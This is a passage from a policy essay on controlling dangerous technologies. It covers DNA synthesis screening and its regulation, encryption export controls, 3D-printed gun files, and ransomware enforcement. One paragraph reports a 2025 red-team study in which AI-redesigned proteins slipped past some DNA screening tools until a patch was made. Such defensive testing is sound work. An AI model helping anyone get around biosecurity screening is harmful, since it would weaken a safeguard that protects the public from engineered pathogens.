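Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on such checks. Its members supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to laboratories doing legitimate research, and they keep screening records for at least eight years. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

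DNA orders are hard to screen because many harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones, which causes false alarms, and because biologists still can't always tell from a sequence what it does. Made-to-order DNA has become much cheaper but expert review of the alarms has not, so companies that screen carefully bear a cost that others avoid. A public list of every dangerous sequence would also be an information hazard. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT, deals with this by comparing orders with the list in encrypted form, so the customer's design stays private and nobody can read the list.

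AI has made it harder to screen DNA orders. In October 2025 researchers from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organisations showed that AI could redesign proteins so that some screening tools missed them. They also helped develop a software patch, and in a second test the patched tools missed only about 3% of the malicious orders.

### The 1918 flu test

With the FBI's approval, Esvelt's team tested the suppliers by ordering pieces of the 1918 flu virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies. Thirty-six shipped DNA, and together they sent enough to make the virus three times over. Esvelt told the Senate that the person placing the orders had used a pseudonym, had no connection with flu research, and claimed to work for an organisation that did no laboratory experiments. All of this was legal, because American rules restrict the complete virus but not the pieces.

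Twelve of the companies belonged to the consortium, which called the study misleading. The consortium said the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had correctly checked both the sequence and the customer. This is a reasonable objection to treating 36 out of 38 as the success rate for a stranger with no credentials, but it is less reassuring about insiders, who have real ones. The test also did not require anyone to turn the pieces into a working virus. Esvelt thinks many high-school students could now assemble them, but other biosecurity researchers regard ordering DNA as only the start of a long and difficult process.

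An attacker needs only one supplier to miss a dangerous order, so the formula for the unilateralist's curse applies to companies as well as to scientists. If every supplier independently caught 90% of dangerous orders, somebody who tried ten suppliers would have a 65% chance of getting at least one order through. But unlike a scientist who decides against publishing, a supplier who catches a dangerous order can help prevent the next attempt by reporting the customer. If every supplier did so, the attacker would have a 90% chance of being reported on the first try.

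How much screening protects depends on whether attackers know which companies to avoid. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers would let an order through. If 80% of companies screen and each of these catches nine dangerous orders in ten, an attacker who picks a company at random has a 28% chance of success on the first order, while one who knows which companies don't screen is almost certain to succeed.

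### Rules in America, Britain and the EU

The US government first published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010. In April 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework requiring scientists with federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers would only have to declare that they complied. The rule was due to take effect in April 2025, with stricter checks on shorter sequences from October 2026.

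In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to produce a new version of the nucleic acid synthesis screening framework within 90 days. Epstein and colleagues write that the order rescinded the old framework, while ASPR's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says that agencies would "revise or replace" it. Researchers were unsure which rules applied to them. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

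NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a new U.S. policy under which federally funded scientists will have to buy made-to-order DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, including with mock attacks. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes this as a move away from relying on suppliers' own word. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy will be in full force in October 2027.

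| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | National policy, November 2026 | Guidance, October 2024 | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 |
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their custom | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| Penalty | Loss of funding; liability for defrauding the government | None | Up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue |
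| Status | Takes effect in stages until October 2027 | In use | Lawmakers may adopt it in 2027 |

The European details come from Mehta and Hopkins (2026), *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. They note that China has no national screening rules, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the consortium. American buyers account for 30–40% of the world market, so foreign companies that want their business have a reason to screen. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that strict rules could entrench large companies, which can comply more easily than small ones.

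The American policy covers federally funded organisations, which *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* puts at roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. That figure overstates the protection, because an attacker can choose to be in the remaining quarter. Companies that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but a company that sells only to private buyers has little reason to. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Esvelt told *Science* that someone could also spread small orders among several suppliers, none of which would see enough to be suspicious. A central authority that saw everyone's orders could catch this, and the Harvard biologist George Church proposed something similar in 2004.

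Congress could close the gap for private buyers. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, a bill that would require every company selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines in the United States to screen. The House has a counterpart, H.R. 10197. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists and former White House officials called in June for compulsory screening. Major American DNA companies also support legislation, presumably in part because it would force competitors who skip the checks to do them. NTI, a non-profit that wants such a law, hopes the next Congress will pass a combined bill early in its term.

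### DNA printers in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no company sees the order. If such machines became common and unrestricted, the choke point would largely disappear, because governments would have to watch thousands of users instead of a limited number of suppliers.

The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The new policy also requires the machines to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This should work well for ordinary users. But a determined user who has the machine can spend time looking for a way around the block, an opportunity that a DNA company's customers never get.

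The rule applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University and one of Lewis's co-authors, points out that many machines are already in use, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. She also notes that biologists can alter an organism's DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She supports screening as one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

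### Punishment after an outbreak

A deliberate epidemic might begin with a few people in different cities who seem to have flu, whereas a murder investigation usually begins with a body and a place. If infections doubled every four days, one case would become about a thousand in 40 days and about a million in 80. Arresting the culprit at that point would not slow the disease. Investigators might not even be sure there was a culprit; scientists and governments still disagree about how Covid-19 began.

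Since 2004, anyone who makes the smallpox virus without permission has faced 25 years to life in prison under American law. That may deter somebody who wants to live and expects to be traced. The June 2026 letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* makes this argument for keeping records of DNA orders, stating that "awareness of traceability itself deters misuse". Records might worry someone like the sender of the anthrax letters, but not a person who expected to die in the epidemic. The threat of prison also does little to stop a virus from escaping by accident from a careful scientist's lab.

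The threat of punishment works much better on DNA suppliers than on their most dangerous customers, whom no penalty may deter. The smallpox law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless relative used in the vaccine, and DNA companies feared that an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious crime. The law was badly drafted, but that fear helped persuade the companies to organise and agree on common checks. A company has a known address, and it has assets and a reputation to lose. An inspector can test it with a fake order before anyone is hurt, so a fine of 5% of its revenue can change what it does.

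## Encryption software and printable guns

Screening DNA orders gives governments some control because a company has to make and ship each molecule, but a computer file needs no supplier once other people have copies. The United States used arms export rules to try to restrict encryption software in the 1990s and designs for printable guns from 2013, but both spread anyway. Most people who study encryption are now glad that it spread. Governments worried about printed guns have turned to controlling the guns, their parts and, lately, the printers.

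### Why encryption counted as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s governments and armies did most of the serious work on it, and reading other countries' messages was a large part of intelligence. The United States therefore put encryption software on its list of munitions and required a licence to export it. A State Department official explained, in a statement quoted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999), that encryption would make it easier for foreign governments to hide military communications, and for terrorists and drug smugglers to hide their plans. Encryption injures nobody by itself, but the government feared it would lower *s*, the chance that someone stops an attack in time.

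In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Others posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. In 1993 federal investigators began examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

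The rules were easy to get around. From the end of 1996 they covered a program on a floppy disk but generally not the same program printed in a book. The company Zimmermann founded printed the code of a later version, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild it. The rules mostly restrained law-abiding people. Fletcher's opinion mentions a professor, Peter Junger, who said he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules.

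### Bernstein and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that he needed a licence for the program, the instructions in plain English and the academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper in 1995, after he sued.

Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a joke about the rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn any input into a short output that is very hard to reverse. He thought the distinction was absurd because anyone could build an encryption system around such a function, and he showed how in Snuffle, in fewer than four printed pages. He left the hash function out, so the code he wanted to publish couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added one.

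In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can control a machine without the user learning anything from it. Fletcher thought this argument went too far, because computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that should not let officials require licenses for speech.

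She also objected to the licensing process. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no time limit applied once they referred a case to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court. She stressed that the holding was narrow and that much software expresses nothing. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that nearly everyone who wants encryption code wants to use it, not read it, so exporting the code was more like exporting a tool.

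The ruling is famous for establishing that code is speech, but it has no force as a precedent because the court withdrew it a few months later to rehear the case, and the rehearing then became moot. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) had predicted that the decision, if it survived, would force the Clinton administration to rethink its whole encryption export policy. The administration changed the policy anyway, under pressure from software companies that were losing sales to foreign rivals. From January 2000, companies could export most encryption products of any strength after a single government review, and people could post free source code online if they notified the government.

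### What the controls delayed and what they cost

For most of the 1990s, American companies could readily export encryption only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. An eavesdropper can try all 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) such keys. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit message in about eight days, using computers at the institutions where he worked. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about ten billion billion years (2⁸⁸ seconds) to try every 128-bit key, a length that American customers could use.

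The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products. Many companies didn't want to maintain two versions of their software, so some sold the weaker export version to everybody. American intelligence presumably read more foreign messages for several years as a result, but nobody outside the agencies can say how useful that was. The controls did little to keep strong encryption from a careful terrorist or a hostile government, since either could download PGP.

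Some of the harm from the export rules came much later. Programmers had built the weak "export-grade" option into the software that secures websites, and much of that software still accepted it after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites, including the National Security Agency's own site, into using the weak keys.

Secrecy about centrifuges was probably worth trying even though it failed. The encryption controls also failed, but they look mistaken, because encryption protects far more people than it endangers. A National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Banks, hospitals and shops now depend on encryption, and billions of people use it to send messages. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies, US officials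 advised people to use encrypted apps.

Police forces still complain, with some reason, that encryption hides evidence from them, but they have found other ways to get it. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and read its users' messages for weeks. Thousands of arrests followed. Hacking a network full of criminals is harder than reading everyone's messages, but it leaves the public's security mostly intact.

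### The Liberator files

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group that wants everyone to have access to guns, posted the design of the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules* judged that it was not "by any metric, a good gun."

On 8 May 2013 the State Department told the group to take the files down while it reviewed whether posting them had exported technical data about weapons without a licence. The group complied, but said people had already downloaded the files "hundreds of thousands of times", according to Small Arms Defense Journal's *Defense Distributed*. If there were 100,000 copies and each independently had a 99.99% chance of being lost or deleted, the chance that all of them would disappear would be 0.9999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.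 The files remained available on public sites such as The Pirate Bay.

The department then took nearly two years to decide that most of the files needed a licence. The digital-rights group EFF says the department acted only after Defense Distributed sued.

An appeals court refused in 2016 to suspend the rules while the case continued. Davis (2016), in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, compared the two possible mistakes, much as Judge Warren had in the *Progressive* case. If the court wrongly kept the restriction, the group would lose its rights for a time, but if it wrongly lifted the restriction, the group would post new files that would stay online "essentially forever". Judge Jones dissented, noting that in nearly forty years of such controls the department had never before acted against anyone for posting files on the internet, and that the world was already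 "awash with small arms". Davis answered that the world was not yet awash with the ability to make untraceable guns with almost no skill.

Davis's argument is good for files that nobody has released, but much weaker for the Liberator. Americans could legally have the files and print the gun. The government was trying to keep the files from foreigners, but it had no practical way to separate the two groups online. Lawfare pointed out that anyone could download such a file, including terrorists and people in countries with strict gun laws.

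In 2018 the Trump administration settled with Defense Distributed, agreeing to let it publish its gun files and paying some of its legal costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia immediately sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change. New Jersey's attorney general had separately threatened legal action, and the files came off the group's website. From August to November the group mailed them to customers on USB drives. New Jersey then made it a crime to give printable gun files to anyone in the state without a gun manufacturer's licence.

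Defense Distributed put the files back online in 2020, with checks meant to exclude foreigners and unlicensed people in New Jersey. It also challenged the New Jersey law, and lost in February 2026. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the US Constitution's free-speech clause can cover code only if the use that a law restricts involves expressing or communicating ideas, so "purely functional" code is not covered. Krause observed that a bank robbery might teach onlookers how to rob a bank, but nobody has a free-speech right to commit one. The group's complaint hadn't explained what was expressive about its files, and the group had declined a chance to add the missing facts.

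In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, without any further proof. Edwards (2026) reported in September, in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, that the court had told New Jersey to respond. The court may still decline to hear the case.

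Krause's test happens to fit the danger fairly well. Files that a machine can use without human understanding are the least like arguments, and they also give the most help to people with no skill. A printer file replaces some of the tacit knowledge that the reader of an essay on gunsmithing would still have to acquire. If the test survives, lawyers will probably try to apply it to downloadable AI models, whose billions of parameters nobody can read as text.

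### Kits, serial numbers and possession

American law has long let people make guns at home for their own use if they can legally have guns. A rifle's lower receiver, the part that holds the others together, is legally the firearm, so it ordinarily carries the serial number and its sale may require a background check. Other parts usually need neither a serial number nor a background check. Companies exploited this by selling deliberately unfinished receivers, often in kits with everything else a buyer needed. The finished weapons, called ghost guns, have no serial number, so police can't trace them to a first buyer.

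Gun kits were useful to people who could not pass a background check. In 2017, a California man barred by a court from having guns built his own rifles and killed five people.

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that treated many of these kits as guns. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the rule requires sellers to hold a federal licence, run background checks on buyers, keep records of sales and put serial numbers on the kits. Manufacturers and gun owners argued that Congress had never given the agency power over unassembled parts.

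The Supreme Court upheld the rule on 26 March 2025 by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion focused on a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which a buyer could turn into a working pistol in about 20 minutes with common tools, according to The Washington Times (2025). He reasoned that the kit's purpose was obvious even though the buyer had to assemble it. The decision was limited because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so they had to show that it conflicted with the law in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that the court found the law covered at least some of these products. Howe, in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”*, notes that the justices left room for later challenges over particular guns. A kit that requires special tools or expertise might still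 escape regulation.

The ruling covers businesses that sell kits and parts, but not a person who prints a receiver at home from a free file and buys the remaining parts separately. About a third of the states go further and ban or regulate home-made guns without serial numbers, and New Jersey also forbids unlicensed people to print guns.

Police recoveries of home-made guns suggest why governments were worried. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) reports that police sent federal authorities about 1,600 home-made guns from crimes in 2017, and nearly 27,500 in 2023. This seventeenfold rise is hard to interpret. The Justice Department report behind the figures didn't give the number of printed guns, and many of the guns must have come from kits. Police probably also became better at recognising and reporting home-made guns. Some of the guns may never have been fired,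 because the only offence may have been carrying them. Police also submit several hundred thousand guns a year for tracing, so home-made ones were still a small minority.

The figures therefore can't show whether the 2022 rule worked. It did at least give the authorities businesses to sue and inspect. Polymer80, once a leading seller of kits, closed in 2024 after several cities and states sued it, but there is no such business to pursue when someone prints a gun alone.

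### Blocking the printer

States have responded by targeting both the design files and the printers. In October 2025 California widened the liability of people who knowingly help others make guns illegally. In May 2026 New York banned the sale and distribution of gun design files. According to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026), it also banned possessing them with intent to make guns, or devices that turn a pistol into a machine gun, without a manufacturer's licence. Like the federal law on teaching bomb-making, the possession ban requires intent, so it doesn't cover people who are merely curious. That requirement also makes the offence hard to prove before someone starts printing.

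New York's law will also require new 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. Software would compare each design with a library of known parts and reject close matches. The requirement begins in 2029 at the earliest, or later if a panel of experts decides that the technology isn't ready. California passed a similar law in the autumn. It exempts existing machines and depends on an industry standard that nobody has written yet (Morales, 2026, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*).

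Software that stops 3D printers from making gun parts works on the same idea as the block on benchtop DNA synthesisers, but it faces extra difficulties because guns are made of tubes, plates and brackets, as are many other things. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, warns that the software could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun parts. As with the software in Bostrom's surveillance scheme, even an accurate program would mostly stop innocent people, because gun parts are presumably a tiny share of what people print.

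People who were rightly blocked could alter the design and try again, or use an older printer. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that his group supports the legislation but "it's not going to work". An employee of Physna, which sells software for matching shapes, said the technology was ready. Neither is neutral, since Physna would profit if its employee is right and Decker has reason to dislike a costly mandate. Decker's objection still seems stronger for determined criminals, but a block might do more against a curious teenager who would give up after the first refusal.

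### Where a printed gun is worth having

American civilians own more than one gun each on average. An adult with a clean record can buy a reliable one in a shop, and many people without a clean record can steal one or get a friend to buy one. A printed gun takes longer to obtain and may work less well. But it requires no background check and leaves no record of a purchase, so it suits people who can't pass the check or fear being traced. In the best-known American case, police say that the gunman who killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in New York in 2024 probably used a printed gun. Small printed parts that make a shop-bought pistol fire automatically may be a greater danger in the United States than printed guns, because they make an already common weapon deadlier.

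A file for printing a gun removes a larger obstacle in countries where guns are scarce, but even there it has led to few known killings. In October 2019 a German extremist attacked a synagogue in Halle with home-made guns, some of which had printed parts. He wanted to show that such weapons worked, but they jammed repeatedly, and he could not get through the locked door of the synagogue, where about fifty people were worshipping. He killed two people outside. Gun laws and the prospect of prison had not stopped him from attacking, but the jams and the locked door probably saved many lives.

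After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, resistance fighters made printed guns in workshops, then replaced many of them with captured or bought weapons when they could. They had a cause, time to practise and no police in the areas they held, a combination that few criminals in Europe or Japan have.

Japan has been quick to punish possession. In 2014 a court sentenced Yoshitomo Imura, a college employee, to two years in prison for making printed pistols, although he had hurt nobody. Japan has so few guns that police can treat almost any unlicensed one as a sign of trouble. American police can't, because so many people there own guns lawfully.

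It did not protect Shinzo Abe, the former prime minister. In July 2022 a man shot him dead with a gun he had built from metal pipes and other ordinary materials. The man did not use a printer, so controls on printers or design files would not have helped. In 2024 Japan made it an offence to publicly incite people to possess guns illegally, which can include posting instructions for making them.

Ammunition is a better point of control than the gun, because a printer can't make a working cartridge. Britain and Japan license ammunition as well as guns, whereas most American states let adults buy it with few formalities. Someone in London who downloads a perfect design still has to find cartridges, and may have to ask a criminal, who could be an informant. These controls will sometimes fail, as the killing of Abe showed. But a gunman usually kills a few people at a time, and the police can investigate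 and learn from each shooting, even when the gun's design is permanently online.

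## Hacking tools and offenders abroad

Someone who fires a printed gun has to be near the victim, so the police at least know which country to search, but a hacker can rob a company on another continent. Many hackers live where the victim's police can't arrest them. Most want money, and they want to stay alive and out of prison. They would probably weigh a serious risk of punishment much as Becker's model assumes, but the risk they face is small.

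### WannaCry and NotPetya

For years the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret because its hackers had a tool, EternalBlue, that used the flaw to take over computers through a network. Somebody stole the tool, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put it online. Central Florida Public Media's *WannaCry Ransomware* (2017) reports speculation that the NSA warned Microsoft only after the theft, and a statement by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, seemed to confirm this. The warning still came in time for Microsoft to write a *patch*, an update that removes the flaw.

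| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch |
| 16 March | The US government urges users to install it |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May | WannaCry attack |
| 27 June | NotPetya attack |

WannaCry was *ransomware*, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. It copied itself between unpatched computers and affected more than 200,000 in at least 100 countries. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public-spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health service had sent its hospitals critical alerts about the patch in March and April. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the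 patch. The damage would have been worse if a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had not activated a "kill switch" in the program on the evening of the attack.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It entered companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread using EternalBlue and passwords stolen from infected machines. The passwords let it reach computers that had been patched against EternalBlue, so patching gave less protection than it had against WannaCry.

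Rough estimates of WannaCry's worldwide cost run from about $4 billion to $8 billion, and the usual figure for NotPetya, also rough, is $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million to NotPetya, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Much of the harm fell on companies that NotPetya never infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption spread from the firms directly hit to their customers and multiplied the initial drop in profits fourfold.

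The attackers behind WannaCry collected only about $140,000 in ransom, so even the lower estimate of the damage is more than 20,000 times what they gained.

### What it takes to punish a hacker

Punishing a hacker requires reliable attribution, jurisdiction and a government willing to make the arrest.

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack, and a trial requires proving it. Hackers work through other people's computers and sometimes plant false clues. The Russian military hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics made their program look North Korean. Ukraine blamed Russia for NotPetya almost immediately, but Britain and the United States did not do so publicly until February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack.

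American law applies to a Russian who hacks a hospital in Ohio, but the FBI has no jurisdiction to arrest him in Moscow, and Russia's constitution bars the government from extraditing Russian citizens.

Russian police could arrest him, and they have occasionally made such arrests. In January 2022 they detained members of the ransomware gang REvil after American requests. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and that cooperation largely ended. Moscow has even less reason to arrest its own officers. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* on NotPetya promised "international consequences". These were mainly sanctions, followed in October 2020 by American charges against six Russian military intelligence officers, none of whom has stood trial.

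All three conditions have to hold at once, so improving only one of them may achieve little. Suppose investigators identify half of all offenders, and 2% of those come within reach of a government that can and will arrest them. The chance of arrest is then 1%. Identifying every offender would raise it only to 2%. At 1%, the penalty would have to be a hundred times as bad for the offender as the gain is good before it outweighed the crime, and no prison sentence is that bad when the gain is a few million dollars.

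Police do catch offenders who live in or visit cooperative countries. The FBI arrested Hutchins himself in August 2017, as he was leaving a conference in Las Vegas, for banking malware he had written years earlier, and he pleaded guilty. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Spanish and German police broke up a gang called KillSec in 2026 and arrested three people, one of them a 16-year-old. An indictment that never leads to a trial still confines a suspect to countries that will protect him, but many people would accept that for a few million dollars.

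### LockBit

Ransomware gangs often work like franchises. A core group writes the software and runs a website that threatens to publish stolen data, while *affiliates* break into companies and hand over a share of each ransom. LockBit was the largest such gang in the early 2020s. In February 2024 police from ten countries, led by Britain, seized its servers and took over its website in Operation Cronos. In May the United States charged a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, with running the gang, and imposed sanctions on him together with Britain and Australia. He is presumably still in Russia. Rostislav Panev, a developer accused of working for LockBit, lived in Israel, which arrested him and extradited him to the United States for trial.

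Khoroshev remained free, but his business shrank considerably. LockBit fell from first place among ransomware groups in 2024 to 35th in 2025, according to Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025*. It relaunched, but had fewer victims with each quarter of 2026. Pogorelec reports that researchers suggest affiliates who had moved to rival gangs saw no reason to return.

The operation also changed what victims believed about paying, because the police found that LockBit had kept data it had been paid to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that many advisers had recommended paying, on the theory that a gang would keep its word to protect its reputation. Sanctions also make paying riskier, since a company that pays a sanctioned person may be breaking the law.

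Other gangs soon took LockBit's place. They listed 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record, and 117 gangs claimed at least one victim, up from 91 the quarter before. The real growth was somewhat smaller than these counts suggest. The websites mostly list victims who have refused to pay, so the lists get longer when more victims refuse, even if the number of attacks stays the same. One gang also posted a batch of what seem to have been old cases.

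### Why fewer victims pay

The best-known estimates of ransom payments come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. It raises each year's total as it identifies more payments.

| Year | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | About $900 million expected |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* compares the first estimate of payments for 2025 with a later estimate for 2024. The first estimates for both years show a rise of about 1%, so payments probably didn't fall in 2025. They did fall in 2024, by more than a quarter.

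Enforcement deserves some of the credit for that drop, which came in the year of Operation Cronos. Another leading gang, ALPHV, disappeared that March, three months after the FBI disrupted it. But ALPHV's leaders also left with a $22 million ransom, part of which they owed to an affiliate, so the gang may have ended because of greed as well as the FBI's action.

Since then, the main change has been in victims' behaviour. Chainalysis found that the share of victims who paid fell from 63% in 2024 to under 30% in 2025, while claimed attacks rose by half. If both figures describe the same victims, the number of payments fell by about a third. The median payment more than quadrupled, so the total paid barely changed. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* lists better incident response, pressure from regulators and the break-up of large gangs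 as reasons more victims refused to pay. Some of the small gangs that replaced the large ones write such poor software that victims can recover their files for free.

Other firms' figures differ. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) summarises data from the security company S-RM, in which the share of victims who paid rose from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, recorded its lowest share of victims paying in the second quarter of 2026 and a slight rise in the third, when nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment. Each firm sees only its own clients, and Coveware has some interest in telling people they needn't pay, because it belongs to a company that sells backup software.

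Better defence and more refusals therefore seem to explain most of the recent decline in the share of victims who pay. Enforcement seems to have helped mainly by breaking up gangs and exposing their broken promises. Fear of prison explains very little, since attacks have not become rarer. Backups reduce what an attacker can earn even if he is never caught.

Gangs have adapted by stealing data and threatening to publish it, since backups don't protect against that. Coveware describes members of the Silent Ransom Group walking into law offices disguised as IT staff and copying files from the computers. Doing this exposes them to arrest by local police, a risk that hackers working from Russia don't face.

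Police can also reach some of the businesses that gangs depend on. "Bulletproof" hosting companies, for example, rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. American and European authorities have sanctioned or indicted people behind several of these companies, and courts have sent some of those people to prison. The companies are a partial choke point because one host may serve dozens of gangs.

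### The Binance theft

On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea two days later, in a statement quoted in Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Attributing the NotPetya attack had taken most of a year, but the faster attribution did not change the chance of an arrest.

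American prosecutors had already filed a criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer in September 2018, over WannaCry and other attacks. McGuireWoods' *CISA, FBI and Treasury Guidance on State-Sponsored Cryptocurrency Malware* (2021) describes the indictment of three North Korean hackers in February 2021. The thefts grew anyway. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) attributes about 59% of the $3.4 billion stolen in 2025, or $2 billion, to North Korea.

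North Korea's hackers work for the government that would have to arrest them. Disobeying that government is probably more dangerous for them than being wanted by the FBI. As in nuclear deterrence, other countries know which government to retaliate against, but they have few penalties left to threaten. North Korea is already under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world, and attacking a nuclear power over stolen money would be reckless. Sanctions may also give North Korea more reason to steal, because theft replaces foreign currency that they cut off.

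Taking the money back worked better than threatening the thieves. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies had frozen about $3 billion within days, nearly half of the total. The thieves moved the rest too quickly, using about 12,000 digital wallets and switching to a new one every 25 seconds, and some trading platforms argued that they could not block transactions. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that this group sells what it steals almost immediately to Chinese money launderers, who then bear the risk of a freeze. If launderers lose enough money to freezes, they should pay North Korea less for the proceeds of the next theft.

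### Export rules for intrusion software

Governments have also tried to control the tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, now 42, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export they will control, each through its own laws. In December 2013 they added tools for creating, delivering and controlling "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it. Their main concern was European companies that had sold spyware to repressive governments.

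Security researchers objected that the wording covered their own work. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a small program that exploits it and sends the program to the software's maker. If the maker or a colleague was in another country, the researcher might need an export licence first, and the flaw would stay open in the meantime. When the United States proposed its version in 2015, it received hundreds of comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands of licences. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate new flaws so that companies can fix them, because it found the legal position too complicated.

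The American government dropped its draft and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack.

The narrower rules are useful because they let a government refuse a spyware company a licence. Italy withdrew the general export licence of one such company, Hacking Team, in 2016. But the rules would not have stopped WannaCry or NotPetya, because the thieves who took EternalBlue ignored export controls, and North Korea and Russia have hackers who can write their own tools. The first version of the rules, like the encryption controls of the 1990s, mostly burdened people who obeyed the law.

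### Telling everyone about a flaw

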